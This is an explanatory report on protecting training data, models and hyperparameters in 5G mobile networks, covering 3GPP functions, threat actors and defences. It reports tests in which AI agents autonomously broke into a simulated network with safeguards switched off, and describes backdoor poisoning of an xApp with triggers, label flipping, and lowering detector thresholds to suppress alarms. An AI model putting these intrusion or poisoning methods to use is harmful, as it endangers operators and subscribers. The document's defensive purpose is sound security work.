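# Protecting training data, trained models and hyperparameters in mobile networks from theft and tampering

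## What AI assets does a mobile network hold, and what does securing them mean?

A mobile network is the system of base stations, cables, computers and software that connects phones and other devices to one another and to the internet. Operators now run parts of it with machine learning, which fits a model to past examples and applies it to new cases. These models forecast how busy a cell will be, estimate where a phone is, or flag faults and attacks. An *AI asset* is anything whose theft or alteration would harm a learning system: its data, its weights (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), its hyperparameters (settings chosen by people or a search procedure), its code and its records. A competitor or spy may want to copy these assets. Someone who alters them can cause bad decisions, because the network acts on the model's output.

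Most of the vocabulary comes from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a consortium of standards bodies that writes the 5G specifications. Its documents specify how machines exchange data and models but leave the learning algorithm to the companies that build it. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European edition of one of these specifications, treats the algorithm as proprietary and out of scope. The contents of a model file therefore vary by vendor.

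### Where learning takes place

*AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, a 2024 paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, divides a network into five logical parts: the radio access network, the core, the transport network that carries traffic between sites, the interconnect network that connects to other operators, and management. Machine learning takes place mainly in the radio access network, the core and management, and also on customers' devices.

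The device can run models that help it choose a radio beam or work out its position. In a study of how its working groups use AI terms, 3GPP (2025) separates models that run entirely on the device from models that run entirely in the network. It also defines two-sided models, in which the device computes the first part of an answer and the base station finishes it, or the other way round. Part of a two-sided model is therefore held in hardware the operator does not control.

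A model that runs on a phone must also be delivered to it. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) describes delivery over the control plane, which carries the network's signalling, over the user plane, which carries customers' traffic, or over a mix of the two. The control plane encrypts the file over the air and protects it there against tampering and replay, and the operator has full control of the channel. However, a large model can crowd out the network's signalling.

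The radio access network consists of base stations, each serving one or more cells. A cell is the area one transmitter covers on one frequency band. Models in this network help save energy, balance load between cells and steer phones from one cell to the next.

The core admits subscribers, tracks them and routes their traffic. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes what Release 19 of the standards added there. One addition is a forecast of signalling storms, which are sudden surges of control messages that may start in a faulty component or in masses of small connected sensors. Another helps the core's policy function choose settings for a connection. Previously, the function picked settings, checked whether the user got the service quality the application needed, and repeated this if necessary, sometimes several times. Now it can request candidate settings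 with a prediction of the user's experience under each.

The management system configures and monitors all of this. It has its own analytics and can supply trained models to base stations and the core.

A model may be trained in one place and run in another, in which case it has to be transferred. Under ETSI's management specification, a base station may train the model it uses or run one that the management system has trained. For the core network, the specification covers training and running models within the core. A model for management analytics may be trained inside or outside the function that runs it.

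### The functions that hold data and models

The 5G core is a collection of network functions, software components that offer services to one another. 3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024) assigns machine learning to the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which produces statistics and predictions about the network. An NWDAF can contain one or both of two logical functions. The Model Training Logical Function (MTLF) trains models, and the Analytics Logical Function (AnLF) uses them and shares the results. The two can be in NWDAFs from different vendors, so an MTLF may publish an interoperability indicator, which lists the vendors allowed to obtain its models for each type of analytics.

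Several other functions support the NWDAF. The Data Collection Coordination Function (DCCF) collects data on behalf of other functions, so the source doesn't have to send the same report to each recipient. The Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF) is a store whose contents include collected data and trained model files, according to 3GPP's *ADRF* entry. The Network Repository Function (NRF) is the core's directory. Functions register with it, use it to find each other, and obtain access tokens from it. Each token is a signed, expiring statement that a named function may use a named service.

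This division of labour concentrates assets. Many data streams pass through one DCCF, and an ADRF may hold a year of measurements alongside the models trained on them. The NRF's entry for an MTLF lists the kinds of analytics the MTLF has models for and sometimes the areas they cover.

Open RAN uses standard interfaces to let an operator build a radio access network with parts from different suppliers. Its control platform is the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which has two parts. The near-real-time RIC runs control loops of roughly ten milliseconds to a second, and the non-real-time RIC runs slower ones inside the management layer. Both run applications, often from third parties, which are called xApps on the near-real-time RIC and rApps on the non-real-time RIC. An xApp might move phones off a crowded cell, while an rApp might set the policy for when to do so.

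### From raw measurements to a live decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary example of how these assets arise, an operator with 1,000 cells wants to predict what share of each cell's radio capacity will be in use an hour later. Each cell reports its load every 15 minutes, which makes 96 reports per cell per day and about 35 million a year across the network. If each report holds ten 4-byte values, a year of reports takes up 1.4 GB.

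ETSI's management specification lists the data a training function may use, including performance counters, traces, radio-failure reports, measures of service experience, alarms and configuration changes. The counters mostly describe cells, but traces can describe individual phones, which makes them far more sensitive. Forecasting cell load probably doesn't require traces.

The DCCF gathers the reports and passes them to the NWDAF. Preprocessing code then fills gaps, scales the counters to a common range and computes features, which are the model's derived inputs, such as the mean and variance of the load over the past four hours. According to ETSI's telecom report, choosing features requires the knowledge of the network's operations centre staff, so the code contains some of their expertise. The code must also be deployed with the model. If a model was trained on loads between 0 and 1 and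 then receives loads between 0 and 100, its forecasts are worthless, even if its weights are intact.

The MTLF then trains the model, which has weights *w* and hyperparameters *h*. For a fixed *h*, training searches for the *w* that minimizes the average error on the training data, L_train(*w*, *h*). The program repeatedly makes forecasts, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. In the example, *h* includes the number of layers in the model, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the number of past hours used as input. Training does not set these values, so engineers or a search program try several values of *h*, train once for each, and keep the one whose trained weights give the smallest error on separate validation data.

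Some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, have no use once training ends, but others still affect the running system. Certain anomaly detectors, for instance, use a setting for the expected share of anomalies to place their alarm threshold. On 100,000 records, a setting of 1 per cent yields about 1,000 alarms and a setting of 0.1 per cent about 100. An intruder who can lower the setting from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and have the detector refitted or its threshold recomputed, can therefore suppress about 90 per cent of the alarms.

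Test data are a further portion that the engineers set aside. The one difference from validation data, according to 3GPP's study of terms, is that testing assumes no further tuning of the model. If engineers try fifty settings and keep the one that scores best on the validation data, that score is partly due to luck and overstates the model's performance, so only untouched data give a fair estimate. The operator here might train on data from January to September, validate on October and November, and test on December. In the lifecycle in ETSI's management specification, a model that fails its test goes back for retraining. After a few such rounds against the same December data, the test set has in practice become a second validation set.

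A model that passes may go through a trial in an emulated network. The MTLF then stores the file, for example in the ADRF, and the AnLF requests it. Under 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, the MTLF returns the file's address and may add the period and area for which the model is valid. These details are part of the model's metadata, along with whatever the vendor records about its version and training.

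At one in the morning, the AnLF forecasts a load of 6 per cent for a cell in a business district. The management system, which requested the forecast, has a rule that allows it to switch off cells expected to stay below 10 per cent. It switches the cell off, and a neighbouring cell takes over its few phones. The operator sets this rule, because 3GPP lets the recipient of analytics decide how to use them.

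Later measurements are used in the next round of training, but a sleeping cell reports no load. For such cases, 3GPP's architecture includes feedback information indicating to the NWDAF that a recipient acted on a forecast and may have changed the outcome. These records are also assets, because without them the next model could wrongly learn that the cell is empty every night, when it reported no load only because the last model helped to switch it off.

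The finished model has two million weights at 4 bytes each, or 8 MB in total, which a 100 Mbit/s link copies in about 0.64 seconds. According to Taksande and colleagues, the standards provide for model downloads at up to 1.1 Gbit/s outside hotspots, and at that rate the copy takes 0.06 seconds. The year of measurements would take nearly two minutes to copy at 100 Mbit/s. The hyperparameters fit in a short text file. An alarm for unusually large transfers might catch someone copying the measurements, but it would probably miss someone copying the model.

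### What theft, tampering and loss would do

Security engineers usually classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only permitted parties can read an asset. Integrity means that nobody can change it without permission. Availability means that it can be used when the network needs it. The table applies these properties to the cell-load model and includes a few effects that matter more for other models, such as anomaly detectors.

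| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Operator: rivals see traffic site by site. Vendor: rivals can train a similar model. Subscribers: any traces can reveal where they were. | Operator: the model learns false patterns, and cells sleep at busy hours. Vendor: a sound design gets the blame. Subscribers: slow or dropped connections. | Operator: no retraining when traffic changes. Vendor: no way to repair the model. Subscribers: service worsens gradually. |
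| Validation data | Operator: a sample of its traffic leaks. Vendor: rivals see which cases it tunes for. Subscribers: exposure if traces are included. | Operator and vendor: they pick the wrong hyperparameters. Subscribers: poorer forecasts, poorer service. | Vendor: tuning becomes guesswork. Operator: updates arrive late. Subscribers: little effect. |
| Test data | Operator: a supplier can tune its model to the test. Vendor: an honest one loses to a rival that saw the test. Subscribers: exposure if traces are included. | Operator: it accepts a bad model or rejects a good one. Vendor: a lost sale or a hidden fault. Subscribers: they live with the bad model. | Operator: no sound basis for approving a model. Vendor: delayed delivery. Subscribers: little effect at first. |
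| Weights | Operator: attackers can rehearse on a copy. Vendor: it loses the product of its training. Subscribers: a copy may give away details of the training data. | Operator: wrong forecasts, perhaps only for chosen cells. Vendor: claims for damages. Subscribers: congestion or lost coverage. | Operator: a return to fixed rules and higher power bills. Vendor: urgent support work. Subscribers: little, if the fixed rules work. |
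| Hyperparameters | Operator: attackers learn alarm thresholds and stay below them. Vendor: a rival skips the costly search. Subscribers: no direct harm. | Operator: the next retraining gives a worse model, or a detector goes quiet. Vendor: faults that are hard to trace. Subscribers: attacks go unnoticed. | Operator: it cannot reproduce the model. Vendor: it must repeat the search. Subscribers: little effect. |
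| Preprocessing code | Operator: attackers learn which counters to falsify. Vendor: its expertise leaks. Subscribers: no direct harm. | Operator: intact weights give wrong forecasts. Vendor: the fault looks like its model's. Subscribers: congestion. | Operator: the model cannot run. Vendor: urgent repair. Subscribers: little, if the fixed rules work. |
| Metadata | Operator: outsiders learn which models run where. Vendor: rivals learn its versions and customers. Subscribers: no direct harm. | Operator: it loads an outdated or substituted model. Vendor: blame for a file it never supplied. Subscribers: the wrong model's errors. | Operator: it cannot tell which model is current. Vendor: it cannot trace a fault. Subscribers: slower repairs. |

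Sources use these headings slightly differently. ETSI's telecom report borrows a list of attackers' goals from the US standards institute NIST, in which "availability breakdown" means that a deployed model performs worse. A model that runs but forecasts badly would come under availability in that list, whereas the table puts deliberate alteration that causes this under integrity.

For this model, loss of availability is the mildest harm, because the operator can keep every cell awake and pay for the electricity. This works only if the older method still does, and 3GPP asks that operators be able to fall back to running the network without AI whenever its performance would otherwise suffer. Tampering is worse because the operator has no reason to fall back until someone notices it.

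Operators and vendors also want to keep different secrets, partly from each other. An operator may not want its vendor to see traffic data, and a vendor may not want the operator, or a rival with equipment in the same network, to read its model's weights. A vendor can hide its model's design from other vendors by shipping it in a proprietary format, such as a binary file for a single type of device. This does little to stop someone from copying the file, because the copy still runs on the same type of device.

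### The basic tools

Encryption turns data into a form that nobody can read without a key. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between two machines, such as when the AnLF downloads its model, and usually uses TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so someone who steals a disk from the ADRF can't read its data without the key. Neither protects data while it is being used, because the AnLF ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Trusted execution environments address this gap with hardware-protected areas that are meant to keep out even the host's operator.

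Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection, usually with a certificate and a key that only that party holds, while authorisation determines what that party may do. An AnLF from one vendor can prove its identity and still have no right to another vendor's model. 3GPP's *Authorization of NF service access* specifies that the NRF acts as the authorisation server in the 5G core. The ADRF checks that whoever requests data may use its services.

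A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input is the 8 MB model or the 1.4 GB of measurements. Changing one bit of one weight gives an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. To detect tampering, the operator can compare the digest of the file it is about to load with the one it recorded when the model passed its test. This check is unreliable if the recorded digest is stored in the same folder as the model file, because an intruder who can replace the file can replace the digest as well.

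A digital signature fixes that weakness. The vendor computes the digest and signs it with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. Signing therefore gives assurance about where data and models come from, which Ericsson calls authenticity and lists alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. It protects only against changes made after signing. If someone falsified the load reports before the vendor trained on them, the vendor will sign a bad model and the signature will still be valid.

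## Who could steal or alter these assets, and how would they reach them?

An attacker's initial access mostly determines what they can do to a learning system. A rival company and a foreign intelligence service with the same stolen maintenance password can open the same files, even if they want different ones. It therefore makes sense to sort attackers first by access and then by motive.

### Six starting points

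Any subscriber has limited access to these assets. A subscriber's phone sends measurements that may end up in training data, so its owner can report false ones, perhaps to get better service or to cause disruption. The phone may also hold a model that the network delivered to it, or the device's half of a two-sided model. Someone with the right tools can try to copy that model from their own handset unobserved, and a rival chipmaker might want to study it. Subscribers cannot directly reach the weights in the core network.

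Outsiders usually break in through a stolen password, a phishing email or an unpatched internet-facing server. These don't normally lead straight to the ADRF. The intruder lands on an office computer or a management server and looks for passwords and connections that lead further in. The first AI assets they reach are probably engineers' working copies: extracts of training data, preprocessing code and hyperparameter files. Criminals mostly want money, from a ransom or from selling subscribers' data, but they may also do damage they didn't plan. Ericsson points out that someone who exploits an ordinary weakness can compromise a learning system without knowing it is there. For example, ransomware could encrypt the ADRF's disks.

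An operator's employees can steal or alter these assets using the access they have for their jobs. An analyst can read the measurements, the test data and the forecasts, and an engineer who configures a detector can change its alarm threshold. The 8 MB cell-load model is small enough to email. An employee may copy files before leaving for a competitor, or alter them because of a grudge or a bribe.

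Suppliers with maintenance access can sometimes reach more of these assets than the operator's own staff can. A technician who investigates bad forecasts may need the model file, the code, recent inputs and permission to install a replacement. Technicians have the same personal motives as the operator's employees, and their company has a further motive because one operator's traffic data would help it improve a product it sells to other operators. A supplier may also hold accounts at many operators, which makes those accounts worth stealing.

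Other software on the same cloud is a less obvious threat. Operators increasingly run network functions as virtual machines or containers, which let several programs share a server while keeping them apart. If the separation fails, another program, such as a malicious xApp in Open RAN, may be able to read or change the memory where the AnLF keeps its decrypted weights. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) covers several such failures. A program may escape from its container, take over the layer that separates it from others, or infer another program's secrets through a side channel, such as the timing of operations on shared hardware. Whoever controls the program could be, for example, a competitor who wants the weights or an intruder who wants to reach other systems.

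A state actor already inside the core has the widest reach. If it controls a function with valid access tokens, it can query the NRF to find out which MTLF trains which kind of model, collect data passing through a DCCF and copy files from the ADRF. Intelligence services mainly want to know where people are and whom they call, so they would value traces of individual phones far more than a forecast of cell load. A state preparing for a conflict might care more about altering the model so that cells enter sleep mode at a bad moment, which would look like a software fault, at least for a while.

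### How published analyses rank the attackers

Kumar's (2024) master's thesis, *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks*, written at Aalto University with Nokia, gives the most detailed ranking for the radio network. It examines a feature similar to load balancing that runs inside a physical base station and learns from phones' measurements. Three team members analysed the feature independently, using approaches centred on the system, the assets and the attackers, then reviewed the results together. Kumar describes six groups of attackers from the operator's point of view and lists what members of each might know and do.

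| Group | Knowledge of the system | Alter training data | Alter the model | Alter live inputs | Alter source code | See inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's development team | Full or partial | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feature's maintenance team | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's other employees | Partial | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Operator's employees | Minimal | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
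| Operator's contractors | Minimal | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other outsiders | Minimal | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The maintenance team is the only group with all five capabilities. The developers know the most about the model but have no control over the operator's data, while the operator's staff have the data but know little about the model. Outsiders can reach the source code if the vendor builds its product on open-source components, because they can tamper with those components before the vendor downloads them. An individual may not have all of their group's capabilities.

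The thesis does not score the groups, but Kumar's poster on the same project, *Security for AI/ML in RAN applications*, calls attackers with inside knowledge and access "more dangerous" and names training data as the most vulnerable asset. The thesis supports the judgement about insiders with a list of fourteen known attacks on learning systems. Kumar considers nine of them possible for this feature, and six of those nine require access inside the base station, including altering the trained model and imitating it by observing its inputs and outputs. An outsider could swamp the system with fake devices, or infer general facts about the training data from the settings the network sends to their phone. An outsider could also try to plant a backdoor, a pattern hidden in the training data that later triggers a wrong decision, but Kumar considers this much harder without access to the collected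 data.

Someone who steals a model could attempt two attacks that Kumar rules out. The first is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Kumar excludes it because an insider can already see the data. That is true of a technician who has both the data and the model, but a rival who has stolen only the weights has good reason to try it. The second is data reconstruction, which recovers individual records. Kumar excludes it because it requires querying the model, but a thief with a copy can query it without limit.

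The analysis also assumes that the base station is a secure environment and leaves out cloud deployments, so it doesn't cover attacks by software on a shared server. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that specifies Open RAN, covers the cloud in the document ETSI published. The document's catalogue of threats runs to nearly fifty pages and also includes both RICs, their applications, open-source code and physical access. Only about one page deals with threats specific to machine learning. That seems reasonable, because most of the ways an attacker could reach a model would work on any server.

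The Alliance's method ranks threats instead of people. It rates each threat's severity and likelihood in separate steps, then evaluates the risk from the two ratings. Suppose a supplier's technician uses a maintenance account to replace the cell-load model's weights. The new weights behave normally except in 40 of the 1,000 cells, all in one city centre, where they forecast a load below 10 per cent during the evening rush. The management system therefore switches those cells off. A simple illustrative risk score multiplies severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

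Only 4 per cent of the cells are switched off, but they are next to each other, so no neighbouring cell can take over their phones and thousands of people may lose coverage. That justifies a severity of 3. The technician has the file, the knowledge and the right to install a replacement. However, few people are in this position, most have no motive, and the maintenance account may leave a record of who logged in. A likelihood of 2 seems fair, which gives a risk of 6 out of 9. If a second person has to approve each new model, the likelihood falls to 1 and the risk to 3. A rule against switching off adjacent cells together would instead reduce the severity.

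Copying the same weights might score 1 for severity and 3 for likelihood, which also multiplies to 3. The operator would be wrong to treat a quiet theft and a rare blackout as equivalent just because their scores match. The vendor would also rate the theft as more severe than the operator does, because the stolen model is its product. The likelihoods are judgements, since there are no counts of past attacks on such models.

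### What intruders have taken from operators

Attacks on operators in general are documented. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, noticed unusual outbound traffic on 18 April 2025 and disclosed a breach four days later. In July, a joint team of government and private investigators reported that the first infection dated from August 2021, more than three and a half years before SK Telecom noticed the traffic. The team found 33 kinds of malware on 28 servers. The intruders had taken 9.82 GB of SIM data, about 27 million records, which included subscriber identity numbers and the secret keys used to authenticate SIM cards to the network. Passwords that SK Telecom had stored unencrypted helped them move between servers.

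Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. US officials said in December 2024 that the group had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected records of who had called whom, intercepted some calls by people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that the intruders had kept access to one network for more than three years. They mostly used stolen logins, and they copied configuration files from network equipment.

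The published findings on these two campaigns mention no stolen model or training set, and there appears to be no public record of such a theft from a mobile operator. This is some evidence about the motives of the intruders, who had years to search the networks and took subscribers' keys, call records and wiretap information. These are useful to a spy whether or not the operator uses machine learning.

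The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that nobody has copied a model. Breach laws mainly require companies to report the loss of personal data, and a file of weights doesn't clearly count as personal data. SK Telecom's investigators lacked firewall logs for about two and a half years of the intrusion, so they could not rule out other losses in that period. A model can also be small enough to miss. The example model is less than a thousandth of the size of the 9.82 GB that left SK Telecom. If only one theft in twenty came to light, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that ten thefts produced no public report (0.95^10).

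Call records and location logs can also be used to train models of how subscribers move and communicate. Someone who steals them may therefore have stolen a training set, even if the operator reports only a theft of customer data.

### How AI agents change the cost of breaking in

Breaking into a well-kept network used to take skilled people weeks. AI agents, in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step, can now do much of that work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, a model had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly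 defended network. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful break-in was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (12 completed runs) and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (11 completed runs). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. They therefore started roughly where an intruder would be after taking over an office computer. The result is informative about moving from that computer to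 a model store, but much less so about getting in from outside or staying hidden for three years, as the intruders at SK Telecom did.

Zero Energy also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, so it doesn't represent a 5G core well. It is more like a vendor's development network, because the fictional company does sensitive commercial research. A thief would look in a vendor's development network for training code, hyperparameters and unreleased models.

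Cheaper intrusion matters most for assets that were previously not worth stealing. Few criminals would have paid a skilled team to steal a cell-load model, but an agent that is already inside can copy one along with everything else. An outsider's likelihood score might rise from 1 to 2 on the illustrative scale. The technician's score would hardly change, because technicians already have access.

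Reports from outside the laboratory broadly support these findings. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers can therefore obtain agents despite the safeguards on leading models, though those agents may be less capable than Astra.

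The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests last summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The unencrypted passwords on SK Telecom's servers were a similar weakness.

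## How are training, validation and test data protected?

The data for a network's models come from many places. In the core, an NWDAF usually subscribes to events at other network functions, which report to it as the events occur. According to *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025), these reports include measurements of service quality and of how much data users transfer, down to individual applications. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces Open RAN data from radio signals at the antenna up to the management layer. Operators usually train models in that layer because it keeps the historical records and has a view of the whole network.

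In the core, a DCCF often sits between the data source and the NWDAF. This complicates authorisation, because one function collects the data and another uses them.

### Who may collect the data

3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* deals with this by means of two access tokens:

1. The NWDAF asks the NRF for a token to use the DCCF's services. The NRF checks the request and issues the token.
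2. The NWDAF sends its data request to the DCCF, with this token and a client credentials assertion, which is a short statement of its identity signed with its own key.
3. The DCCF verifies the token and works out which network functions hold the data.
4. The DCCF asks the NRF for a second token, for use at the data source. Its request identifies the source, the NWDAF and the DCCF itself, and includes the NWDAF's assertion.
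5. The NRF authenticates the NWDAF and the DCCF. It checks that both may use the source's service and that the DCCF may request it on the NWDAF's behalf. The token it issues has the NWDAF as its subject and the DCCF's identity in an additional field.
6. The DCCF presents the second token and the assertion to the source. The source authenticates the NWDAF from the assertion, verifies the token and checks that it includes the DCCF's identity.
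7. The source sends the data to the DCCF, which forwards them to the NWDAF.

The second token must name both the DCCF and the NWDAF. If it named only the DCCF, any function that used the DCCF could obtain everything the DCCF is allowed to collect. If it named only the NWDAF, the source could not check from the token whether the NRF had approved the function presenting it, so an intruder who copied the token and the assertion could pose as the collector.

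An NRF built to Release 16 or earlier neither checks the DCCF nor adds its identity. The source must then use local rules to decide whether to trust the DCCF, so one old NRF weakens the check for the whole exchange.

A second NWDAF may later request data that the DCCF is already collecting. Before the DCCF can send it a copy, 3GPP requires a new token and a new check by the source. If the check fails, the DCCF must refuse the request.

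These measures identify the function making a request, but not who controls it. *Cross-Service Token* (2025) lists earlier attacks on the 5G core in which an intruder took over a properly registered function and used it to reach data or operations beyond the function's rights.

### Transport, consent and roaming

The DCCF can have a messaging framework distribute the data to every subscribed function instead of forwarding the data directly. To do this, it obtains another token and configures the Messaging Framework Adaptor Function (MFAF), which connects the core to the framework. The source then sends its reports to the MFAF, which forwards them to recipients such as an NWDAF that trains models or an ADRF that stores the data for later.

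3GPP requires these transfers to be encrypted and protected against tampering and replay. Without replay protection, someone could record Sunday's genuine load reports and send them again on Monday. Core functions usually protect transfers between them using TLS with certificates on both sides, unless the operator secures its network in some other way. Data from phone applications may come from a server outside the operator's network, in which case it passes through the Network Exposure Function, the core's gateway for outside parties.

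TLS protects data on the link between two machines. The links end at the DCCF or the MFAF, where software decrypts the data before sending them on. An intruder on one of those machines can read every stream that passes through it. The intruder can also change values before they are encrypted again, and TLS on the next link will not detect the change.

Collecting data about individual subscribers may also require their consent. 3GPP's analytics architecture stores consent with the subscription record and ties it to a purpose, such as producing analytics or training models. The NWDAF checks for consent before it collects a subscriber's data and stops collecting if the subscriber withdraws consent. Stopping collection does not change models already trained on the data.

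When subscribers travel, their home operator and the operator they visit may exchange analytics about them or about the network. 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), a draft of the Release 18 rules, describes two ways for the operator providing the analytics to limit what it shares. Its NWDAF can keep a list of the analytics each partner network may receive, or its NRF can specify the permitted analytics in the access token. An operator could let a partner have statistics on service quality but not predictions of where people will go.

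After this check, the answering NWDAF decides whether to anonymise or restrict the result. It must also hide internal details of its network. The draft leaves the methods to whoever builds the function, so protection can vary widely between operators. One might release only totals over thousands of subscribers, while another might just remove phone numbers. Removing phone numbers is weak protection for movement data, because a few places and times often match only one person.

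### Protecting stored data

The first control on data at rest is narrow access rights. The function that collects load reports needs permission to add new ones but not to change old ones. The MTLF needs to read the reports, while the AnLF needs only recent inputs. Nobody should be able to both edit a dataset and approve the edit.

A study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group, cited in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), found no robust authentication or authorisation for Open RAN databases, including the data layer that xApps share. The paper therefore assumes that a malicious xApp can read from and write to that layer. In the paper's attack, the xApp replaces letters in stored signalling messages with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one. A person reading the log does not notice the change, but it alters the input to an anomaly detector that reads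 from the same database.

A digest detects that kind of change if someone computed it beforehand. The operator in the earlier example could store its 1.4 GB of load reports as 365 daily files of about 3.8 MB each and record a 32-byte digest for each file. The list of digests is less than 12 KB, and a digest of the list identifies the whole dataset. The operator records this digest with each training run to show which version the run used. If someone edits a single report from 3 March, the digest for that day no longer matches, and the operator knows which file to restore. The operator should also sign the list.

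Records of origin show which function sent each batch of data, when it arrived and which version of the preprocessing code handled it. Suppose the operator learns in June that a faulty or hostile base station has sent false reports since March. With these records, it can find every dataset that includes the reports and every model trained on them, rather than having to distrust everything since March.

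Protecting training data matters more for models that keep learning. Some intrusion detectors keep a selection of old training records in a replay buffer and mix them into every update so that the model can still detect old attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that corrupting the buffer once affects all later updates. Operators normally retrain to replace a bad model, but retraining with a corrupted buffer reintroduces the bad records.

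Retention limits cap how much data a thief can take at once. A model that forecasts cell load needs at least a year of counters to learn seasonal patterns, but an operator could delete traces of individual phones after 30 days. A thief who copied the store once would then get 30 days of traces instead of a year's. An intruder who stayed for years, as at SK Telecom, would still collect new traces as they arrived.

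Deletion is difficult because copies accumulate in backups and in engineers' working folders. The operator can encrypt each month's traces under a separate key and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, but any extracts that engineers have decrypted remain readable. Deletion also changes the dataset's digest. The operator therefore has to issue a new version and record why it differs, so that a lawful deletion is not mistaken for tampering.

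### Why test data need a separate keeper

Operators use test data to decide whether to accept a model, so anyone who can alter the data can make a bad model pass. For example, a load model's forecasts might be off by an average of 3 percentage points in 960 cells and 50 points in the other 40. Its average error is 0.96 × 3 + 0.04 × 50 = 4.88 points, so an operator that accepts errors of up to 4 points would reject it. Deleting the 40 cells from the test set lowers the average to 3, and the model passes. Overwriting the measurements for those cells with the model's own forecasts would be harder to notice, because no cells would be missing.

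The people who train a model, or who can change its training data, should have no write access to the test set. For a model from a vendor, the operator should keep the test set on a system the vendor can't reach, run the test itself and give the vendor only the scores. The operator should also check the error for each cell, since the average can look acceptable even when the model does badly in 40 cells.

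Validation data can't be protected quite as strictly as test data, because engineers use them every time they compare hyperparameters. The operator can make them read-only and record each change. Someone who tampers with them can lead the engineers to choose bad hyperparameters, but a sound test set should still show that the resulting model performs poorly.

Label flipping is an attack that changes the correct answers in the training data but leaves the inputs alone. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims may detect it through abnormal test errors, but only after they have paid for the training. This works only if the test set is clean. In a mobile network, the same cells usually supply both sets, for example training data from January to September and test data from December. A cell that sends false values all year corrupts both, and the model then scores well because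 its forecasts agree with false measurements. Restricting access to the test set does not help in that case. The operator needs some measurements from another source, such as test phones or traffic counts from the core network.

### When a genuine source sends false values

Authorisation, TLS and digests protect a value after the source has reported it, but they cannot show that the value was true. Suppose the true average load is 50 per cent and 5 per cent of the reports falsely give it as 100 per cent. The reported average becomes 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 52.5 per cent. The false reports may all come from registered base stations, arrive over TLS and have correct digests in the archive. A check for impossible values would also accept them, because a cell can be fully loaded.

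A rise of 2.5 points in the network's average does little harm if the false reports are spread evenly across the 1,000 cells. If they all come from 50 cells, the average rises by the same amount, but the model learns that those 50 are permanently full and never puts them to sleep. To make a cell sleep at the wrong time, an attacker would report low values instead. If the cell's true average were 12 per cent, the attacker would have to replace more than a sixth of its reports with zeros to bring the average below the operator's 10 per cent threshold.

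The attacker could be a technician with access to a base station, or someone who has broken into one. *Rogue Cell* (2025) studies an attack from this position in Open RAN, in which an untrusted cell inside the network misleads the traffic-steering xApp with false reports. The attack targets a running model, but if the operator stores the reports and trains on them, they also poison the training data.

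### Poisoning experiments and defences

In *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues planted backdoors in an xApp through its training data. The xApp learns by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting itself according to the rewards. At each step it receives eight measurements, including data rates, error rates and signal strength, for each of the latest 20 time steps. It can either maintain service quality or degrade it. The data came from Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator.

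The team tried four published attacks. In one, TrojDRL, half of the training episodes contained a trigger, which was a particular distortion of the measurements, and the poisoned rewards favoured the harmful action whenever the trigger was present. The finished xApp behaves normally until someone feeds the trigger into the live measurements, and then it degrades the service. An ordinary acceptance test would miss this because its data don't contain the trigger.

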